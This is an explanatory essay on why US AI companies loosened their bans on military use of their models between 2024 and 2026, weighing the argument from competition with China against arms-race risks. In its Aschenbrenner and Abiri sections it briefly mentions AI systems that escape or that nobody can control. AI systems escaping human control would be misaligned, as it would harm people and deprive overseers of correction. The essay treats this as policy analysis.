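# Competition with China as a reason for dropping limits on military AI, and the arms race it may feed

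## The restrictions on military use and the terms of the dispute

Several American AI companies used to forbid military use of their models, or at least their use for weapons and surveillance. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all loosened or removed such rules, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began to press for contracts without them. Executives and officials gave competition with China as one reason, though sometimes only by implication. They argued that if American firms withhold their best systems from the US military, China will gain the advantage. Critics reply that this reasoning starts arms races. The dispute goes back to 2017 and 2018, when Google took on work for the Pentagon, thousands of its employees objected, and China published a national plan for AI.

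### What a use restriction is

A use restriction is a company's rule against using its AI for a stated purpose, such as designing weapons or secretly tracking people. Most of these rules appear in an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers make the policies binding by including them in their terms of service or in a model's licence. If a customer breaks a rule, the developer can reduce the customer's query limit or close the account. Many developers also train their models to refuse requests that the policy forbids.

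The company that writes the rule also enforces it, and outsiders can see little of how it does so. Of ten leading developers that Stanford researchers examined in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification when they did so. Enforcement is easier when a company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can look for violations much as a social network moderates posts. Klyman considers strict enforcement nearly impossible once people can download the model and run it on their own machines. He thinks the rules still have some effect, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it.

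Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. Klyman notes that a weapons manufacturer might obtain a private contract permitting what the public policy forbids, and regulators and the public would see only the public policy. Cloud providers that resell a model add to the uncertainty, because developers often don't specify whether resellers must enforce the original policy. A published ban is therefore weak evidence that no military uses the model.

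A law binds every company in the country, courts enforce it, and only a legislature can repeal it, whereas a company can quickly rewrite its own policy. Klyman found that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies required them to prohibit any particular use. China's 2023 rules go further by obliging providers to act against users who break the law, and official guidance from February 2024 lists forbidden uses such as subverting state power and harming national security. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies contain clauses that closely match that guidance. These clauses protect the state from users, while an American company's ban on military use restricts the state as a customer.

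If the United States and China signed a treaty to keep AI out of some class of weapon, each would give up the same thing. A use restriction binds only the company that adopts it, and no Chinese firm has to match it, so people can argue that it gives China an advantage. Negotiators have not agreed on such a treaty. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* describes an April 2024 conference in Vienna where European ministers and campaigners complained that a few powerful states, including the United States, Britain and Israel, were blocking binding limits on autonomous weapons that most countries wanted. In the same article, Human Rights Watch took Google's later decision to drop its pledge as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law.

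A use restriction also differs from a safety measure that slows development, though the two are easy to confuse. Halting a training run or holding a model back for months of testing delays AI itself, whereas a company that bans weapons work can still build its next model as fast as before. Dropping the ban changes which models the armed forces can get and what they may do with them, but it does not improve the models, except perhaps through the money from a military contract. So anyone who claims that a use restriction makes the United States lose its lead has to explain how military access affects that lead, a step that an argument about slower research would not need.

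### Project Maven and Google's principles of 2018

The first prominent restriction of this kind came out of a dispute over drone footage. American drones had recorded more video than human analysts could watch. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply machine learning to the problem. Its first job was to provide software to detect and classify objects in video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). In the memo that created the team, the US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work justified the effort by the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He did not say which ones, and ISIS is the only enemy he named.

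That summer, the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reported that the software would look for 38 classes of objects. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". He also said that the Pentagon could only build such a system with commercial partners, and Google became one of them.

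Google's part in Maven became public in early 2018, and employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* in April; Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a higher figure in its title. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel Google's work on Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. According to the *Times*, they worried that software that interprets drone video could also improve the targeting of drone strikes.

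The employees had already faced an early version of the argument that somebody else, in this case Microsoft and Amazon, would do the work anyway. In the passage that Common Dreams (2018) printed, they answered that other firms' participation did not make the project any less risky for Google, given its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users. This is a reasonable reply about Google's reputation, but it doesn't address whether Google's abstention would change what the military ended up with. That question is harder when the competitor is a foreign army.

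Some employees resigned, but the number is uncertain. Peter Asaro, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society and relying on the news site Gizmodo, reported more than a dozen, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Pichai published the company's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, days later according to the Associated Press story in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

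Most of the document consists of broad aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The part that mattered for the military came near the end, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", where Google listed four:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and anything else made or used mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
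- tools that collect or exploit information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was much narrower than what the employees had asked for. Google said in the same text that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The clause on harm allowed a project with a material risk of harm to go ahead if Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The surveillance clause allowed any surveillance that kept to international norms, though it was unclear what those were. It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out even Maven. Software that labels trucks and buildings in a video does not injure anyone by itself,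 and Google did not say how soon a strike would have to follow the labelling for the software to "directly" facilitate injury.

The principles also differed in form from an acceptable use policy, because they were a promise about what Google itself would design and deploy, and no customer had to sign them. Outsiders therefore had no contract to enforce, although employees could press the company to keep its promise. In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian activists cited the principles against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, according to Computer Weekly. Google replied that the project was for everyday government work and was not directed at highly sensitive or classified tasks. The company removed the weapons and surveillance clauses in February 2025, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons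 or surveillance* (2025).

### What the other companies prohibited at the start of 2024

By then three newer sets of rules mattered as much as Google's. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and until 10 January 2024 it listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* barred people from using the company's downloadable model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" or to develop weapons. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had no general ban on military customers, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited designing or using weapons. It also listed "battlefield management applications" among the kinds of covert tracking and targeting that businesses could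 not use Claude for.

OpenAI and Meta had the strictest written policies, but it is doubtful how much their bans did in practice. OpenAI had declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban, and the reporters found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Meta faced the difficulty that Klyman describes for any model people can download. Anthropic's rule was narrower but had a better chance of having some effect, because the company kept Claude on servers under its control and reserved the right to issue warnings, adjust safety settings or suspend access. All three companies relaxed their policies for American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024.

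### China's plan of 2017 and the talk of a race

Neither Work's memo nor Google's principles mention China. China entered the argument because of a document that its State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017, about three months after the memo. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the text in English. The State Council wanted China's AI to match the most advanced levels abroad by 2020. By 2025, China should achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some of its technologies and applications should lead the world. By 2030, it should be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council also listed national defence among the fields where AI would be applied, and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results.

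In the same text, the State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists. It justified its programme by pointing to foreign ones, writing that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for national competitiveness and security and were trying to seize the initiative.

Four of the people who worked on the translation also published a commentary, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In it, Rogier Creemers called it an error to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". He read it as a long wish list for domestic problems, including the healthcare costs of an ageing population, city transport and unaccountable officials, with military modernisation as one goal among many. Elsa Kania took the military side more seriously.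 She noted that China meant to apply AI to command decisions and defence equipment, and she thought it might surpass the United States. The text supports both readings, but a plan only shows a government's aims, and the results may differ.

American public figures mostly took up the more alarming reading and made it stronger. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes him as saying of the Chinese, "By 2025, they will be better than us," and reports his prediction that they would dominate by 2030. The State Council had claimed only that *some* Chinese technologies would reach a world-leading level by 2025. A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence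 Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) dropped that qualification and described the plan as announcing that China would lead the world in AI by 2025. China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017), a summary in an English-language state newspaper, gives a milder version of the 2030 goal, in which China is to be "one of the major" innovation centres. Bob Work, who had founded Maven and since left office, compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in an interview that Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) relayed from the trade publication Breaking Defense. The World Economic Forum headlined a report of Schmidt's talk *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017).

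That story is the race narrative, the public account of AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. People had spoken of a race before. Cukor told his audience in the summer of 2017 that "we are in an AI arms race", but he was talking about the big internet companies. After the Chinese plan, people who spoke of a race usually meant one with China.

### Arms race and security dilemma

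An arms race here means a build-up in which two rivals each increase their military power because the other does. Two armies may both buy AI for reasons of their own, such as spending less on analysts, without being in an arms race. American and Chinese firms competing to sell the better chatbot are not in one either. Defense One reported that Schmidt disliked the term for AI, partly because he thought it limiting or simply wrong to define AI as a weapon. A race narrative is talk of a race, which can be popular where no arms race exists and might help to start one.

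States that want only safety can end up in an arms race. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Suppose a country installs missile interceptors to protect its cities. Its neighbour has relied on missiles to deter an attack, and fewer of them would now get through, so it builds more. The first country responds by ordering more interceptors. Both have spent a great deal and neither feels safer, even though neither planned to attack.

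Whether AI fits this pattern is disputed, as is much else about the case for lifting the restrictions. Three questions need evidence. Did companies and officials give China as their reason, or was the reason something else, such as the value of defence contracts? Is China building military AI, and would American use restrictions help it match or overtake the United States? If the United States lifts the restrictions on that premise, does China respond by building more than it otherwise would have?

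## The argument that competition with China requires dropping the restrictions

The China argument, as people make it about military AI, is that a company must drop its use restriction because keeping it would help China gain the lead in AI. Executives and officials seldom spell out every step. Written out, it has four premises:

1. China will build military AI whatever America does.
2. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse for the world than an American one.
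3. The restriction costs America part of its lead.
4. Nothing short of dropping the restriction will make up the loss.

If China will develop military AI regardless, American abstention cannot keep AI out of war, so anyone who defends a restriction needs a different reason for it. The comparison in premise 2 is needed to show which country should lead, and it also gives people outside the United States a reason to care. Company rules become relevant only with the claim that a restriction reduces America's lead. Even if that is true, the Pentagon might buy from another company, or the company might allow most military work and forbid a few uses. Premise 4 is meant to rule out these alternatives.

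Someone could accept all four premises and still keep the restriction because they think it protects something, such as citizens' privacy, that is more valuable than the lost part of the lead. The premises establish that the restriction reduces the lead, but not that this loss outweighs what the restriction protects.

### The National Security Commission's case

The most thorough official version of this argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals that reported to the president and Congress in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its chair, Eric Schmidt, and vice chair, Bob Work, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" and wrote that the United States must win the competition. They also described it as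 a competition of values, because the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance and repression at home and increasingly abroad.

According to NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, China and Russia both believe that AI will let them offset the technical superiority the American military has had since the end of the Cold War. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* argues that America cannot stay out, because human operators without AI will be too slow to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles, and trying would be "an invitation to disaster". This is the most persuasive part of the case, because even a country that would never attack anyone has to defend itself. But it supports using AI for air defence and network security much better than using AI to choose whom to strike.

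In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners also advised against a global treaty banning autonomous weapons. They said that states had not agreed on a definition of such weapons after years of talks, and that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons at short notice, which no military would allow. They also argued that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so the pressure would fall on the countries that obey international law.

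This argument applies differently to a company's own rule. The problems of defining and verifying a ban mostly disappear, because the company decides what it forbids and polices only its own customers. The complaint that a ban would be one-sided becomes stronger, because China does not have to promise anything. But the evidence that Chinese promises would be empty is thin. The commissioners noted that China and Russia had published nothing like the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Secrecy and an advertisement are reasons for suspicion, but neither shows how China would behave under a treaty it had signed.

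The NSCAI commissioners reasoned differently about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but still expected them to help, because a country has less reason to build a risky launch system if it believes its rivals are not building one. An American declaration might also calm fears of a surprise attack and encourage other countries to follow. So the commissioners thought China's choices might depend on America's in at least one area, which premise 1 denies. They also saw growing signs that China wanted formal talks on military AI.

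Some of their case had nothing to do with China. They argued that better target recognition could reduce the number of civilians killed by mistake, and Work had earlier said that the United States had a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons, as The Next Web (2021) reported. If that is right, a ban on weapons work could mean more civilian deaths even if the United States had no rivals. Critics quoted in BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* said the proposals risked an "irresponsible" arms race, and a commentary in East Asia Forum (2021) urged President Biden to reject the advice on the treaty. The report met less resistance in Washington, where, as The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* observed, it reinforced a view senior policymakers in both parties already held.

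### Karp, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military and so profits when the military buys more AI. In a New York Times essay in July 2023, he argued that America's adversaries would not pause to debate the merits of military AI, so American engineers should help build it. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska added that Silicon Valley owes its rise to the United States and has a duty to take part in its defence. This duty doesn't depend on who the enemy is or on whether a company's refusal would affect the balance of power, so the argument is harder to refute with facts about China. It is also less specific, since a person can owe their country help with its defence and still refuse particular tasks.

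Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI progress became fast enough. His reasoning follows what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Each improvement then speeds up the next, so whoever gets there first pulls further ahead until nobody can catch up. The leader turns this advantage into weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to make nuclear deterrence fail. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that America would win.

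If he is right, it matters far more who builds such a system first than whether the Pentagon may use this year's model to plan strikes, because planning strikes does little to bring the decisive system closer. A use restriction would become important later, once the leading system existed and a government wanted to turn it into military power but the company that owned it refused. Amadori and colleagues also point out that the whole doctrine assumes the winner will be able to control what it has built. People who expect humans to lose control of such systems see no advantage in building one first.

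In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain the lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips, and use it to achieve military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that democracies might "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He accepts that China is a rival and that a Chinese lead would be worse than a democratic one. Yet Anthropic has continued to defend limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even in a dispute with the Pentagon.

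One can consistently want democracies to win and think that two forbidden uses contribute little to winning, or that their harms outweigh their benefits. The comparison of values even gives some support to a limit on surveillance. An American lead is better than a Chinese one largely because the United States is freer, and it would be less clearly better if the American government watched its own citizens as the Chinese government does. Schmidt and Work came close to this argument when they called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent" and wanted democracies to build privacy protections into the technology.

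### What a ban on weapons use costs

Much of the American talk about beating China is about speed. Senator Ted Cruz said the US would win by out-innovating China, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both. Neither remark applies to a restriction on use, which does not slow research. Any harm from such a restriction would have to come from one of four other effects: the armed forces may lose access to good models, the company may lose military data, it may lose revenue, or the military may adopt AI more slowly.

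Loss of access is the most direct effect, and its size depends on who else is selling. If one company refuses and three equally good ones accept, the Pentagon loses little more than a choice of supplier. If all the leading companies refuse, it may have to use an inferior model or build its own. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, which makes a joint refusal more serious. The China argument was therefore strongest at the start of 2024, when OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all had restrictions of some kind. Each company that lifted its ban gave the Pentagon another supplier, so the remaining bans limited its access less.

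How much a ban limits the armed forces also depends on its scope. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* predicts that AI will affect everything from strategic decisions to back-office support. A rule like OpenAI's old one against "military and warfare" would, if enforced, cut the armed forces off from nearly all of that, while a rule against designing weapons would still let them use AI for translation, logistics, maintenance and much else.

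Data and revenue are weaker candidates. A company that works with soldiers might learn how its model fails in military conditions and improve it, but much military data is secret, and the government has good reason to keep it out of models that other customers use. Revenue from the Pentagon could pay for research, but Abiri puts private investment in American AI at $109 billion in 2024, so a contract would have to be worth billions of dollars a year to noticeably change the industry's pace. A contract could still matter a great deal to a single firm, but that is a commercial reason to drop a ban and has little to do with China.

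The remaining issue is how quickly the military adopts AI. The NSCAI, an official commission that wanted America to beat China, argued that military advantage would depend on a force's data, algorithms, networks and weapons, and on the new ways of fighting it developed to use them. A company's model supplies only the algorithms. The commission blamed most of the delay in adoption on the Pentagon, which it said was pursuing AI "without urgency" and had an "Industrial Age mentality". Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. They were writing before ChatGPT, when the military had less reason to want general-purpose models from a handful of companies, so access to those models probably matters more now.

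Premise 3 is therefore true of some restrictions and nearly false of others. A broad ban shared by all the leading companies could deprive America of considerable military capability, but a narrow ban at one company has little effect unless that company's model is much better than the others at the forbidden task.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has examined the related claim that America must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". The rules include licensing, compulsory testing and disclosure, which opponents say slow innovation. Abiri argues that giving them up makes strategic sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules do slow innovation, and the net effect on security is positive. He rejects all three assumptions.

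Those who expect the lead to last cite the expense of data centres, American controls on chip exports and the difficulty customers have switching platforms. Abiri answers that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed by February 2025 on the measures he uses, although the United States had about ten times more AI computing infrastructure than China. He says the gap narrowed because the technology spreads as models get cheaper to train and run, developers publish or leak them, and researchers take what they know to their next job.

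The obvious reply, already part of the dominance doctrine, is that if AI takes over AI research, a country only months ahead at that moment might never be caught. Abiri's figures come from years in which humans did most of that research, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen then. Abiri considers whether early movers gain compounding advantages, but he answers with the history of nuclear, chemical and biological technology. The comparison is weak because none of these technologies improves itself. However, nobody has yet shown that a lead in AI would compound in this way.

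If the closing gap leaves America and China with models of similar quality, the military advantage goes to the force that uses them better, and a ban that keeps soldiers from using them matters more than it would if America were far ahead. But the same spread of technology also gives the Pentagon alternatives. Abiri reports that about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, and the military need not depend on one company's permission when others offer models nearly as good.

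Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow innovation comes mostly from other industries. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision got to market 40% faster than firms going through the standard approval process. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. These cases show that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation, which is the comparison that matters to someone who wants to drop limits for the sake of speed. Abiri also cites a survey as evidence specific to AI. In it, 57% of institutional investors said that clear rules would do most to help a market grow, but the market was digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrency. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and notes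 that American banking reform after the financial crisis added more than $50 billion a year to the industry's costs.

Abiri's better evidence comes from China, which began requiring security assessments of public AI services in 2023. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for approval, though later approvals often took weeks. Yet David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" have hampered its companies as President Biden had. China's rules mostly concern what chatbots may tell the public, however, and Abiri gives no sign that they restrain the PLA, China's armed forces.

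The remaining assumption is that building the most powerful AI first makes a country safer even if it skips safeguards to do so. Abiri thinks deregulation makes a country less safe, because it weakens defences against cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, later helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually may lead governments to deploy systems nobody can control. Models also leak, so an adversary that lost the race could copy the winner's unprotected system. The serious answer from defenders of speed is that these dangers exist whoever leads, and that a world in which an authoritarian state controls the most powerful systems could be worse and permanent. Abiri replies that arriving first is no help if the system then escapes. That is true of a system without safeguards, but a country can try to be first while keeping strong safeguards. Abiri never shows otherwise,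 and his own claim that good rules need not slow anyone down suggests that the two are compatible.

None of this settles the dispute over military use. A government could require strict testing and tight security for every model and still let the armed forces use them for anything lawful, or it could scrap all safety rules while companies kept refusing weapons work. The harms Abiri lists are an objection to the second policy but have little bearing on the first. The dangers of military use are different, and NSCAI listed several despite its enthusiasm for military AI: systems that fail in combat, rival systems that interact in untested ways, and fighting that moves too fast for anyone to stop.

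### "If we don't, someone else will"

Much of the China argument's appeal comes from a claim people also make about arms sales and polluting industries, that refusing to take part achieves nothing if the thing will happen anyway. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that researches them offers him a job, and if he declines, it will hire someone who would do the work with more zeal. Judged by results alone, George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George himself doing the work, against his own deepest commitments.

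The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is good only if the other party really would do the same thing with the same result, and if the objection is to the result rather than to taking part in it. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven objected to taking part, so telling them that another company would do the work did not answer their objection.

People also mean two different things by "someone else". If they mean another American company, the excuse may well be sound, but it undermines the rest of the China argument. If a competitor will sell the Pentagon an equally good model, the first company's refusal does America almost no harm, and premise 3 fails. An executive cannot consistently say both that the refusal makes no difference and that it endangers the country.

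A Chinese autonomous drone does not replace an American one, so if both countries build them, there are two fleets where there might have been one. If China will build its fleet anyway, that shows only that American restraint would not prevent it. To justify an American fleet, one has to show that it would offset the Chinese one, for example by deterring an attack or shooting the drones down. This is easy to believe for air defence but much harder for domestic surveillance, since an American agency tracking people in Ohio does not make Chinese citizens freer or protect Americans from the Chinese military.

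The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If American companies drop their limits because China will build the weapons anyway, and Chinese planners expand their programme because the Americans are building them, each side is right about what the other will do and partly responsible for it. In that case it is false that China "will do it anyway", because its decision depends on what the Americans do.

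## What the companies said when they changed their rules, 2024 to 2026

The companies seldom gave China as their reason for loosening their rules, and only Meta named it when announcing a change. OpenAI put its name to a press release about a race with China, but the release announced a partnership with a weapons maker and came eleven months after OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use. Otherwise OpenAI and Google wrote about democracies and global competition, and Anthropic wrote about the needs of public servants.

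### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

When OpenAI rewrote its usage policies on 10 January 2024, it deleted "military and warfare" from its examples of forbidden activity, so armies were no longer excluded as customers. The new version prohibited users from using the service to "harm yourself or others" and still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm. OpenAI said its rules also still prohibited communications surveillance and the destruction of property.

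OpenAI did not announce the deletion, and it was easy to miss. Bai (2024) recorded the rewrite in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Bai described the rewrite as sorting the existing prohibitions into three lists, with some rephrasing and new examples, and did not mention the military.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesman Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email, he added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old rule excluded this work. At the World Economic Forum,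 Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people took it to exclude uses they approved of, according to NBC San Diego.

OpenAI can't have deleted "military and warfare" for clarity, because the phrase is about as plain as a rule can be, and after the rewrite Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. OpenAI deleted it because it wanted to work with the Pentagon and the rule prevented that. But an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have been enough for the DARPA project. Deleting the phrase also lifted the ban on logistics, planning and intelligence work for armed forces in general, not just American ones.

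None of these statements mentions China. The Washington Times itself added that the Pentagon was seeking an advantage in AI while "adversaries such as China" pursued their own programmes. A reader could easily have attributed that point to OpenAI.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had warned of the risks of military use in a paper written with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, and that language models make errors that could kill civilians. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had raised a related concern in November 2023, when she said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The Intercept also consulted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She objected to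 the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, predicted that OpenAI might read the new wording as allowing it to support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, as long as it did not develop the weapon itself. She thought it would be disingenuous to call that staying out of weapons, because a weapon cannot be separated from the software that directs it. Felix answered such criticism by saying that the ban on weapons and injury applied to use by anyone, "including by the military". His answer addresses the charge that OpenAI would now build weapons, but not Suchman's objection to supporting the systems around them.

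### Anthropic's exceptions and the appeal to democracies

Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions into contracts with particular government customers. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity so that diplomats had time to prevent it. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The company justified the exceptions by citing benefits to public servants and the people they serve, and did not mention China or a race.

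Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) later set out the tests the company applies to an agency, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. These tests would exclude the Chinese government, but also a badly supervised agency in a friendly country. By then the list of remaining bans also included domestic surveillance.

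OpenAI began to write more about rival political systems that summer. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI". On 24 October, the day the Biden White House published a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) set out its own approach to national security work. It wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and that AI could help to "deter adversaries", which it did not name.

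The October statement did not change any rules. OpenAI repeated that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and said that two of its teams would review each proposed partnership. It gave mild examples of possible work: scientific research, logistics, translation, and studying how to reduce harm to civilians. OpenAI thus justified its military work by the need for democratic leadership nine months after removing the ban, which it had explained quite differently at the time. The texts don't show whether it held both reasons all along or found the second once it needed a broader case.

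### ChatBIT and Meta's exception

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had used Meta's Llama model for military purposes (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The report described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had further trained an early version of Llama on military dialogues to process intelligence and inform operational decisions. They called the result ChatBIT and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

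ChatBIT was probably not worth much to the PLA. Its makers claimed that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. They trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that go into most such models. Pineau had an obvious interest in playing ChatBIT down, but the 100,000 figure comes from the Chinese researchers. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two employees of a Chinese state aircraft maker used Llama 2 to work on strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

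Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was true but had no effect, because the researchers already had the model. Meta's ban on military use could restrain only those willing to obey it, and American defence contractors were much more likely to obey than the PLA. This is a good argument for dropping a use restriction on a downloadable model, but it does not apply to models that people cannot download, such as Claude.

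Three days later Meta opened Llama to American agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, announced the change. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) listed 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Scale AI was adapting it for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg did not mention ChatBIT or the ban to which Meta was making an exception. The ban still applied to other armed forces, including the PLA.

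Clegg named China twice, writing that China and other competitors were racing to develop open models and "investing heavily to leap ahead of the U.S.", and that American open models should succeed over "models from China and elsewhere". He argued that the world would probably settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with the Linux operating system, whether or not the United States took part. He thought the standard should be American because it would be used in finance, manufacturing and infrastructure everywhere.

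The competition with China that Clegg described is over whose models the world's developers and businesses adopt, and the armed forces are a small share of those users. He said that open-source systems had helped to build the American military and could strengthen its logistics and cyber defences, but he did not say that the ban was letting the PLA catch up. His argument therefore supports publishing Llama much better than it supports letting the Pentagon use it.

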